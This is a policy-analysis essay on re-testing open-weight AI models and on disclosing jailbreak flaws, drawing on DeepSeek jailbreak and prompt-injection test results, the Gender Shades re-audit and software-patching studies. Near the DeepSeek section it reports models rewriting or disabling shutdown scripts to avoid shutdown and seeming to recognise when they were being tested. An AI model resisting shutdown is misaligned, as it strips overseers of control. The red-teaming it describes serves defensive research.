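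For standby generators, *Inspection Policies* gives an alternative that avoids putting a price on disaster. The engineer chooses the longest interval that keeps the chance of finding the generator broken during a power cut below a set limit. A tester could similarly limit the share of time during which the old result is wrong without anyone knowing. If changes arrive at random, that share is

1 − (1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>) / (λ*T*)

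With four changes a year and a test every three months, at least one change is unnoticed 37% of the time. Testing about every 20 days would reduce this to 10%. For the gravest harms, a limit on this percentage is easier to defend than a testing interval chosen to minimize cost, since people can debate the limit openly without agreeing on the cost of a catastrophe.

### Whether re-testing is pointless without recall

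The simplest objection to re-testing open-weight models is that a bad result comes too late. Nobody can recall the copies, so anyone who wants the unsafe model can keep it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. On this view, the money for re-testing should go into better testing before release.

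In terms of the formula, the objection is that *r* is close to zero. Whether that is true depends on what people can still do after a bad result:

- Hosts can add a filter against a new attack, which protects everyone who uses the model through them.
- Model hubs can put a warning on the download page or remove the files, which mainly stops casual users.
- Users can choose another model, and a warning about a popular one can reach many people who have not yet downloaded it.
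- The developer can fix the weakness in its next version, or decide not to publish the next version's weights.
- Defenders can prepare. If a re-test shows that a model can now exploit a certain kind of software flaw, software makers can look for that flaw first, using the same model on their own computers.
- Regulators can require a new risk assessment or set stricter conditions for the next release.

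In particular, the objection doesn't account for defenders' ability to repair software. Repaired software resists attacks from anyone, including a criminal who keeps an old copy of the model offline, where filters and warnings have no effect.

How much harm these measures avert depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% comes through hosts, whose filters could stop three quarters of that share, and 40% comes from private copies, where warnings and repairs could stop a tenth. Then *r* is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.49, and the best interval in the earlier example is a little over four months. If all the harm came from private copies, *r* would be 0.1 and the best interval would be about nine and a half months.

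The objection is strongest when one capable attacker with a saved copy is enough to cause the harm and defenders cannot prepare for it quickly, as may be true of some biological risks. For these risks, *r* could be below the 3% at which a single re-test breaks even in the example, though re-testing could still be worth the cost because the harm would be much larger. The objection is weak for careless advice from a hosted chatbot, because the host can correct it the same day.

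Testing before release should still come first, because a developer that finds a serious problem at that stage can prevent all of the harm by keeping the weights private. But pre-release testers cannot try attacks that nobody has invented yet. The formula also ignores the benefit of a re-test that finds no new problem, which may allow a company to keep using an older, cheaper model.

Developers can also raise *r* by keeping a contact list of hosts, preparing filters in advance and helping hubs record which models are derived from which. If *r* is low because nobody knows whom to warn, a contact list may prevent more harm than another test.

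### A schedule for an imagined release

Suppose a developer releases Heron, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that can write code and browse the web. The developer records the hash and publishes two baseline results. Heron gives harmful help on 8% of requests under the strongest known attack. After fine-tuning removes its refusals, it solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks.

No single organisation can test everything that matters. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that a company's own teams usually have full access to a system, while outside researchers and users can only send it requests and read the answers. Open weights give outsiders access to the model itself, but only a host can inspect its own filters, and only the organisation using Heron can see the whole application. The table divides the work according to this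 access, and its intervals are illustrative.

| Who | Cheap, frequent test | Deeper periodic test | Triggers for an extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weekly: try newly published attacks on the original checkpoint | Every six months: repeat the worst-case fine-tuning with the latest methods and a larger computing budget | An attack succeeds on more than 20% of requests; a new training method greatly improves similar models; a serious incident; a planned new checkpoint |
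| Host | Daily: compare its answers with those from the published weights and send 50 harmful requests through the live filters | Every three months: a full attack on the hosted service | A change of precision, filter, system prompt or reasoning setting; a rise in abuse; a new published attack |
| Fine-tuner | For each version it might publish: compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests with Heron's | Before first publication, then yearly while people use the model: a full safety test | New training data; a flaw found in Heron; a sharp rise in downloads |
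| Deploying organisation | Weekly: 50 requests through the finished application | Every six months: test the application with all its tools, including attempts to hijack it | A new tool or data source; a change of host; a new group of users; a harmful answer |
| Public institute | Monthly: run one standard test on the ten most used open-weight checkpoints, including old ones | Yearly: a capability test with strong elicitation on those that could do most harm | An attack that works on several models; a major incident; a newly released model that makes up for Heron's weaknesses |

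A filter can stop nearly all of the harm on the host's own service, so the host has a high *r* and tests most often. It does not need to repeat the developer's tests of the bare weights if its copy has the same hash as the developer's. New jailbreaks do not affect a result measured with refusals removed, so the developer's deeper test has a lower λ and can wait six months. The institute has a modest *r*, but it acts for the whole public, so it can help avert a large amount of harm. It also has to divide its budget among many models.

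The small tests can detect only large changes. With 50 requests each time, a tester would usually notice a jump from 5% to 25% but could easily miss a rise to 10%. Weekly tests will also raise a few false alarms each year, so testers should repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

Suppose the developer releases Heron in March, and in April a host switches to a 4-bit copy without telling its customers. The switch should trigger the host's own test. If the host skips that test, the deploying organisation may notice more harmful answers in its weekly test, and can then ask what has changed or move to another host.

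In June, researchers publish an attack that works on 55% of requests. Within days, the developer confirms that the attack works and marks its refusal test result as expired, but its hacking test result remains valid. Hosting services add filters, the fine-tuner checks its own version, and the institute tries the attack on other popular models. People who run private copies get only a warning.

In September, the developer repeats its worst-case fine-tuning with newer methods, and Heron now solves 22% of the hacking tasks. No one can remove that ability from the existing copies. But the institute can tell software makers which kinds of weakness Heron has learned to exploit, and the developer can run the same test on Heron's successor before releasing its weights.

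The developer should test Heron less often as people stop using it. If the harm that an unnoticed change could do falls to a sixteenth of its original level, the best interval under the formula becomes four times as long, so a quarterly test becomes a yearly one. Falling downloads alone do not justify testing less often, because old copies can stay in use inside other products. Before reducing its tests, the developer should ask the main hosts how much traffic Heron still gets and check which popular derivatives are built on it.

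## Whether publishing a flaw makes developers fix it

Much of the benefit of re-testing depends on developers acting on bad results, even if only in their next model. When a flaw in a model becomes public, its developer can fix the underlying weakness, block the published attack and little else, or change nothing. Outsiders can easily mistake one response for another.

Suppose a tester publishes an attack that works on 90% of harmful requests, and the developer later releases a new version of the model. The tester tries the published attack on the new version, along with new variants that exploit the same weakness and worked equally well on the old one. The table gives invented success rates for each way the developer might have responded.

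| Developer's response | Published attack on the new version | New variants on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 5% | 8% |
| Narrow fix | 5% | 85% |
| No change | 90% | 88% |

A tester who tried only the published attack could not tell the real fix from the narrow one. A tester who tried only the new variants could not tell the narrow fix from no change, and might accuse the developer of ignoring a report that it had acted on. (A narrow fix is worth something, because it stops people who copy attacks from the internet and can't adapt them.)

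The comparison is fair only if the new variants are as strong as the published ones. One way to ensure this is to write 20 variants before contacting the developer, then share ten chosen at random and withhold the other ten. If the new version resists only the ten that the developer saw, the fix was narrow. The tester should still explain the general weakness, since the developer can't be expected to guess it from ten examples. The tester can share the withheld variants after the re-test.

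Even a good re-test does not show that publication caused the fix. Newer models tend to be safer anyway, so the tester would also need to know how much models improved when nobody had published their flaws.

### The facial analysis re-audit

The closest study in AI is several years old and concerns a much simpler kind of system. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They were sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service was called Face++. The services were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the three companies the results in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018.

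Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives these figures as percentages, but they are differences between two error rates.) IBM's rate fell least, from about 35% to 17%.

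Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the first audit had reduced disparities much more at the companies it named than at the others.

The timing supports them, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, because no company would want to be the one that failed to improve. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Nobody assigned the companies to groups at random either, and with three in one group and two in the other, one unusual company could change the result.

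The re-audit also used the same photographs as the first audit, so it could not distinguish a general fix from one that worked only on those photographs. The auditors had not given the photographs to any company, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM made its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on that version, against the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, which illustrates why someone other than the developer should do the re-test.

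A later NIST study of 189 face-recognition algorithms still found large racial differences on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The study does not contradict the re-audit, because it did not re-test the same products on the same task, but it shows that one improved score is little evidence of improvement across the field.

Unlike open-weight models, all five products were hosted services that their makers could update for every customer at once.

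### What happens with software flaws

Software offers far more cases. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, and the security site SecurityFocus to test whether vendors patched a flaw sooner once it was public. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

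The first figure means that vendors released patches for still-unpatched flaws at a 137% higher rate, not that they eventually patched 137% more flaws. If a secret flaw had a 2% chance of getting a patch on any given day, a public one would have a chance of about 4.7%. Half the secret flaws would then have a patch after 34 days, and half the public ones after 14.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), again put the increase at nearly two and a half times and found consistent results in a second data set. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that had not come through CERT. Pressure from publicity may therefore be only part of the explanation, since vendors can also act more easily on a report that comes from a trusted coordinator and includes the coordinator's own analysis.

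Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on a software-engineering blog, revisited the data. It plotted the flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that the public ones went unpatched for longer. The blogger suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a revised model.

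That would support Arora and colleagues, but the regression output printed for the first model seems to show the opposite. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are positive, which matches Arora and colleagues' finding of faster patches for both. Read the same way, the model's estimates for flaws of average severity show that privately reported ones were patched faster than public ones in 2001 and 2002 but slower in 2003. Both of the blogger's models also fit the data poorly. The size of the effect therefore seems sensitive to how a researcher adjusts for the differences between public and private flaws, though none of this overturns the original study.

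Publishing a working exploit goes further than disclosing that a flaw exists. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies that used the software also took longer to deal with the flaw, even once a patch existed, so the early release did not seem to create urgency.

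This finding is mostly about customers installing patches, while Arora and colleagues studied vendors writing them, so both could be right. The Kenna study is limited because it includes only exploited flaws, and the researchers acknowledge that published exploit code may make attacks easier to detect rather than more common. The finding is still relevant to open-weight models, because a corrected checkpoint protects only the people who switch to it.

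### Time to fix in 2026

AI tools have recently made software flaws much easier to find. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 public vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If more disclosure alone made vendors work faster, fix times might have fallen by now.

Vendors have not generally become faster at fixing reported flaws. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix them. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, though that figure covers only 28 fixes over six weeks. The Chrome browser team's median for outside reports fell slightly, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

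The median time to fix a flaw stayed just below the deadline for a decade, which suggests that many vendors time their fixes to meet it. The figures cannot show how long the same vendors would have taken without a deadline, and they leave out flaws that vendors never fixed. Unfixed flaws can be the majority, depending on how they are reported.

| Programme | How reports reach the people who fix the code | Share fixed |
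|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Automatically, as part of the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% |

The way of reporting does not explain the whole gap, because the programmes also differ in what they test and in how severe, old and valid their findings are. Some of the bulk reports were recent, and their recipients may still fix the flaws. Even so, a tester who sends an AI developer hundreds of successful attack prompts should probably not expect many fixes. A few confirmed examples, with an explanation of the weakness they share, would be easier to act on.

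Software also gives a rough idea of how often fixes are incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The rate is probably higher for AI models, because a programmer can usually locate a software flaw in the code and check that it is gone, whereas a jailbreak exploits a tendency spread across billions of weights. Training a model to refuse one wording of a request may do little to stop it from answering another.

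### Fixes by AI developers

Some AI developers respond when outsiders report a flaw. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes its tests of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5. FAR.AI found a way past all of the model's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before deploying the model.

FAR.AI also tested whether models would try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas, such as joining an extremist group. Many leading models did so without any jailbreak. FAR.AI sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later found far fewer attempts in the current version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The rate fell by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. According to the newsletter, OpenAI and Google made fixes in response to the results.

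The GPT-5 bypass is the clearer case of cause and effect, because OpenAI received a specific report and acted on it before release. The persuasion results are harder to interpret because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were new models that might have improved anyway. FAR.AI also measured the change with the test it had disclosed, so part of the improvement could be limited to that test. In addition, FAR.AI was judging its own influence, in a newsletter that asked for donations.

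The same newsletter includes a flaw that developers had not fixed. In 2024 FAR.AI found that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning was especially effective at removing safeguards. When it tried this on later models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the closed models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, they still gave harmful answers nearly every time. Google and OpenAI had therefore acted on one kind of report, but either had not acted on this one or had not succeeded. A developer can block a bypass with a filter, but it is much harder to let customers fine-tune a model while protecting its refusals.

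Narrow fixes are common enough that testers plan for them. To rank closed models for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted most public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. They think the mechanism behind an attack often still works after the published version stops working.

Timm and colleagues also found that xAI's closed model Grok improved unevenly between two versions. Experts put together 500 combinations of known techniques. Ten of them worked on most biology requests to Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. A re-test limited to biology would have shown only the improvement. They do not say what xAI changed or whether an outside report prompted it, so the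 improvement may not have been a response to disclosure.

### DeepSeek's models from 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek is the best open-weight example because outsiders have tested its models so often. In January 2025, soon after the release of R1, researchers at the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated attack on it using 50 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, and all 50 succeeded. Other models also did badly in the same test, and ITPro reported attack success rates of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, at 26%, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Dyos's request for comment.

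NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

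DeepSeek knew about the general problem by then. That month it published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* with safety tests of R1 and V3. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research of this kind, and reported that DeepSeek had found open-source models particularly vulnerable to attack. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on open models to add risk controls comparable to its own, according to Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek*.

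DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI measured its capability and cost but did not report repeating the 2025 jailbreak and hijacking tests, so there is no direct follow-up to the 94% result. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject area.

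One of the three was a bypass that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro for every request. Even a narrow fix would have stopped it, so by the standard of the first table in this section, DeepSeek had made no change, at least for this flaw. A test that used only direct requests would have given V4 Pro a perfect score.

Struppek and colleagues do not say whether anyone had reported the bypass to DeepSeek privately, so the company may have missed the post. But they ran their test through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have blocked the known wording with a filter, without retraining the model.

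DeepSeek published new V4 Pro weights on 13 August 2026, three months after FAR.AI's report (NVIDIA, 2026). DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to compare them with the April version, and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that safety had improved substantially, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails around the model recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

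This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's weights have become safer, because one group compared both versions, but it doesn't show that FAR.AI's report was the reason. Concordia AI's summary also groups adaptive attacks together, so it doesn't show whether the old V3.2 bypass still works on the August weights. Rerunning that attack, along with some new variants, would be an easy way to find out.

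### Why the DeepSeek results do not form a trend

The main jailbreak results look like a series, and it is tempting to read them as one.

| Tester and date | Model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | Automated search for a working attack on each of 50 public test requests | Succeeded on 100% |
| NIST, September 2025 | R1-0528 | One common jailbreak, on openly malicious requests | Succeeded on 94% |
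| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4 Pro (April) | Three fixed attacks, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | Succeeded on 98–100% |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro (August) | Attacks that adapted to the model | Safety scores fell by 40–65 points |

The apparent drop to 94% in the second row is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek improved. The two tests used different requests and attacks of different strength. Cisco counted a success if its search found any way through, which is easier to achieve than success with one fixed jailbreak. Even if the tests had been identical, the difference could be chance, because a model with a true rate of 94% would fail all 50 of Cisco's requests about one time in twenty. The last row does not use attack success rates.

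The testers also reached the models in different ways. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines. FAR.AI and Concordia AI sent requests to a hosted service, whose filters or standing instructions could have affected the answers. Even results from one organisation are not always comparable. FAR.AI had already tested R1 in February 2025, but that study, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), examined how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards altogether, not whether prompts could get past them.

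Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August V4 Pro, without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, saw a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, disable shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning. Adding guardrails reduced Concordia AI's figure to 12%, and explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown reduced Fangcun's to 2%. The models, scenarios and remedies differed, so the similar rates do not show that DeepSeek left the problem alone between releases. Both groups also warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

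Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. Concordia AI can say that results were better in August than in April, and CAISI can say that R1-0528 was much easier to jailbreak than the American models it tested alongside. FAR.AI's reuse of the V3.2 bypass is also informative because the attack stayed the same while the model changed. If each new tester repeated even one attack from the previous report, readers could learn far more from the series about DeepSeek's response.

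### Who gains from a fix

A developer that runs a hosted service has good reasons to fix a published flaw. It can often add a filter within days and protect every customer at once. It can also monitor its traffic for the attack. The next public test of the service will show the improvement, and business customers may leave if the service hasn't improved.

A developer that only publishes weights gains much less from fixing a flaw. It has to train a new checkpoint, which costs more than adding a filter. It may earn nothing from the people who run its models, and it may never learn how they use them. Some users don't want the flaw fixed. Several readers who commented on Cisco's report called R1's lack of restrictions an advantage.

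Hosts bear more of the consequences, since their customers see the harmful answers. They can add filters, as DeepSeek advised, but they did not train the model and may lack the skill or money to retrain it. Each party can therefore reasonably see the flaw as someone else's to fix. A Chinese standards body warned that open-sourcing models would "complicate repairs", Open Source For You reported.

Arora and colleagues found that open-source software vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, which is some evidence against the idea that openness makes developers careless. But volunteers can often write a software patch themselves, and users can usually install it with little risk. With a model, outsiders rarely have the original training data, and a new checkpoint can change answers unrelated to safety, so every company that switches has to retest its application.

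Reputation can still matter to a developer that earns little from its weights. The facial analysis audit put pressure on companies by naming them next to their competitors, and safety rankings that include open-weight models could do the same. DeepSeek paid for an independent assessment comparing its model with Z.ai's, Moonshot's and OpenAI's, which suggests that it cares how it looks beside them. This pressure probably works best on companies that want business customers, and hardly at all on anonymous developers who upload fine-tuned models.

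DeepSeek and many other open-weight developers also run hosted services, which gives them a reason to fix the service first. Adding a filter there protects paying customers and improves the service's safety test results, but it leaves the downloadable weights as vulnerable as before. Anyone checking whether such a company has responded to a report should therefore test the service and the weights separately.

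A developer's first chance to fix a flaw in the weights is the next release. A report is most likely to influence that release if it arrives while the developer is still training the model. The V3.2 bypass was public before V4 Pro came out, and DeepSeek could have found the problem by running known attacks on the new weights before publishing them.

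## When to publish flaws in weights that cannot be recalled

A tester who finds a flaw in a released model must decide whom to tell and when. Software researchers usually choose coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish after an agreed time. The case for waiting depends on the developer being able to fix the flaw, users receiving the fix, and the flaw staying secret until they do. If all three conditions hold, publishing early helps attackers and gives users little they can act on.

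With open weights, the answer depends on which copies the tester has in mind.

| Premise | Copies run by a host | Copies people have downloaded | The developer's next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can fix the flaw | Yes, and a host can add a filter without the developer's help | No, the developer can only offer a new checkpoint | Yes, if the report arrives before release |
| Users will receive the fix | Yes, once their host acts | Only those who choose to switch | Yes, everyone who uses that version |
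| The flaw stays secret until then | Perhaps, for days or weeks | No fix will ever reach every copy, and anyone can search the weights for flaws unobserved | Doubtful, if an earlier version with the same flaw is public |

Standard disclosure practice suited FAR.AI's bypass of GPT-5's safeguards, which OpenAI fixed before deployment. FAR.AI put off sharing more about its testing until after a disclosure period, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. With open weights, a fix will never reach every downloaded copy, so any delay has to serve some other purpose, such as giving hosts time to add filters.

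Whom the flaw hurts also matters. A jailbreak helps the person running the model harm others, and that person doesn't want a fix. A hijacking weakness harms the person running the model, who would probably be glad to switch to a safer checkpoint or disconnect the model from their email. Nobody has a list of the people running private copies, so only a public warning can reach them.

### Publishing everything, the result alone, or nothing

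FAR.AI's policy is to report flaws to developers when a patch is possible, and to share "unpatched or unpatchable vulnerabilities" with the wider community so that companies, policymakers and researchers can make informed decisions, according to Struppek and colleagues' report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If no fix is coming and nobody publishes the flaw, companies are left relying on a refusal result that is no longer true. A company that knows about the flaw can add a filter or choose another model. Publication may also make the developer more careful with its next version, just as publishing software flaws seems to make vendors patch faster.

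The main objection appears in the same report, where Struppek and colleagues warn that a bypass for an open-weight model allows widespread misuse indefinitely once someone shares it.

Released weights cannot be recalled, but this objection overstates how much harm one publication adds, because other people are also looking for bypasses. Suppose equally good bypasses would otherwise become public at random, at an average rate of μ a year. The average wait for the next one is then 1/μ years. If μ is four, publishing a bypass today gives attackers one about three months earlier on average. The objection applies fully to an attack that nobody else would think of for ten years.

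Skilled attackers gain little from a published jailbreak, since they can remove a downloaded model's refusals by fine-tuning. A jailbreak is more useful to people who lack that skill, and to those who use the model through a host and cannot retrain it. A host's filter can stop the second group, which is a good argument for telling the main hosts about the method a week or two before publishing it.

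FAR.AI's policy doesn't quite settle such cases, because the same flaw can be patchable in one place and not in another. For example, DeepSeek could have filtered the attacks on V4 Pro on its own service but not on downloaded copies. The word "unpatched" also covers flaws that a developer could still fix but hasn't. A tester following the policy needs to decide how long a developer can leave a flaw unfixed before it counts as unpatched.

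A tester can also publish the result and withhold the method. This tells users that the old refusal result no longer holds, without giving an attack to people who can only copy one. *Our Commitment*, from the research project Failure-First, describes a policy of telling the vendor first and then publishing the general pattern of a weakness without usable instructions. It also promises to open the project's datasets and tools so that others can check its findings, which is hard to reconcile with withholding the method.

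How long withholding an attack's details delays attackers depends on how hard the attack is to rediscover. Struppek and colleagues estimate that their three attacks on V4 Pro would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, so withholding the details of these attacks would delay a determined person by a few hours at most. Without the method, outsiders also can't verify the result, and hosts can't build a good filter. The tester can solve both problems by giving the method privately to the hosts and to another laboratory that can confirm the result.

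The security company HiddenLayer has a rule for flaws that a vendor is unlikely to fix in time. The maintainer must first post an advisory listing possible mitigations, and HiddenLayer may then share details to help others protect themselves. This rule adapts well to open weights, where the developer could use the advisory to recommend a filter to hosts and a newer checkpoint to everyone else. If the developer doesn't answer, the tester can write the advisory.

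The most cautious course is to tell only the developer and the authorities. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that posting a powerful jailbreak publicly is unsafe because bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before developers patch the affected models. Developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so that risk never ends. If a jailbreak draws out serious help with biological weapons, one reader with a saved copy of the model could do enormous harm, and most users would gain nothing from the details.

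Complete silence is still risky, since companies may go on offering the model to the public without a filter. The developer may also prefer not to publicise a flaw in a product it is promoting. A tester can limit both problems by announcing that the earlier safety result no longer holds, without naming the subject area or the method, and by setting a date to reconsider what to disclose.

For an ordinary jailbreak, the best course is probably to give hosts and the developer the method at once, publish the result within a couple of weeks, and publish the method later if it would help other researchers. A hijacking weakness needs a faster public warning, because the people at risk can protect themselves once they know. For the most serious biological or chemical flaws, the method should be shared only with the few people who can use it for defence.

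### Where to send a report

Many AI companies make private reporting difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 64% had some channel for reporting flaws, whether a paid bounty programme, a set of rules or just a contact address. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

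Even a company with a channel for reporting flaws may not want the report. Jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection (the technique behind agent hijacking) and 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). These priorities suit a company protecting a secret model. Extraction hardly matters once the weights are published, because anyone can download the model, but jailbreaks still matter a great deal.

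Piao and colleagues drew their sample from the product lists of the market-research firm Gartner, so it includes many companies that build applications on other people's models. The 46 companies that clearly explained which AI reports they would accept were typically model providers. The percentages therefore don't describe open-weight developers as a group, and some of these developers do better. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers the security of the company's models as well as its systems, and states when the company treats outside research as authorised.

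Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared the forms used by 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the forms belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accepted reports only about those companies' own systems. The other eight, run by bodies such as the software-flaw coordinator CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, accepted reports about any system. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know suitable channels existed.

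Longpre and colleagues also found that most of the systems collected only the model's name, or left other details to a free-text box. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they needed to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it, and where the reporter was, since location can affect which law applies. A report on an open-weight model should also include the file hash, the numerical precision, and any system prompt or filter. Without these, the developer of a model with hundreds of quantised copies may be unable to reproduce the flaw, or may spend a week searching the weights for a fault that one host introduced.

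The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to try to satisfy both. It has six required fields and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Reporters can download the finished report and send it privately, or use the tool to send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

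The team includes people from CERT/CC, Hugging Face and Google, which should help the tool gain acceptance. But the nine people consulted from AI developers all came from Western companies, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. A shared reporting form has limited use for open weights if the developers of the most popular models don't receive the reports.

Some flaws are too dangerous to report through an ordinary form. According to AI Frontiers, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has no safe way to report it outside a bounty programme, and some researchers avoid those programmes because they don't want to stay silent permanently. Its authors had to use personal contacts to get the right teams to look at their findings. A government institute that accepted such reports for any model would help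 researchers who lack those contacts.

### When one flaw affects many models

A flaw in a popular base model may exist in hundreds of derivatives and in the services that run them. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report rarely pass it on, so a finder who tells only the base model's developer can't assume that anyone else will hear of it. Recipients of a report need different amounts of detail.

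| Recipient | What it can do | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Fix the next version and protect its own service | The full method, the hash and the test settings |
| Main hosts | Filter the attack | Enough working examples to build and test a filter |
| Makers of the most used derivatives | Check whether their versions have the flaw, and replace them | The test, or an offer to run it for them |
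| Model hubs | Put a warning on the base model and its known derivatives | The result and the affected hashes, without the method |
| Organisations using the model | Change host, switch checkpoint or remove a tool | The result, the affected versions and temporary protections |
| A government institute, for the gravest flaws | Test other models and warn defenders | The full method |

Before contacting anyone, the finder should try the attack on a few popular derivatives of the base model. Fine-tuning can remove a weakness or add one, so derivatives may not share the base model's flaw. If the attack works on most of those tested, the finder can warn people about the whole family without testing every model.

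Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of *k* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking the method before publication, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is 10% with five recipients and 44% with 29, the number of hosts that Li and colleagues counted on one platform. The finder should therefore start with the few hosts that carry the most traffic and keep the private period short. Hubs also have incomplete records of which models were derived from which, so a private mailing list will always miss some derivatives, and their makers will depend on the public notice.

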